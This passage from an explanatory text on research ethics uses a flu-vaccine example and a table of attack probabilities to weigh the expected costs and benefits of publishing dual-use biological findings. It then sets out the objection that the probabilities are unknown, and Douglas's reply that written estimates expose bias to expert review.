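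The most serious objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. In the flu example, the vaccine would save an expected 2,500 lives (0.5 × 5,000), so the scientist should publish only if the chance of an attack is below 2.5 per cent.

| Chance of an attack after publication | Expected lives saved by publishing |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,000 |
| 1% | 1,500 |
| 2.5% | 0 |
| 5% | −2,500 |
| 10% | −7,500 |

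A researcher who would publish at a 1 per cent risk of misuse but not at 5 per cent has no good way to tell which risk she faces. Terrorist attacks using new biological discoveries are too rare to give a reliable average, and she knows little about who might read her paper. She may also want to publish for the sake of her career, which could lead her to underestimate the risk without realising it.

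Douglas accepts that such calculations will often be wrong and suggests treating them as an imperfect guide. He also points out that a scientist who relies on intuition still has to judge how likely the outcomes are. Writing the probabilities down makes bias easier to notice and lets a committee of health and security experts challenge any estimates it finds implausible.
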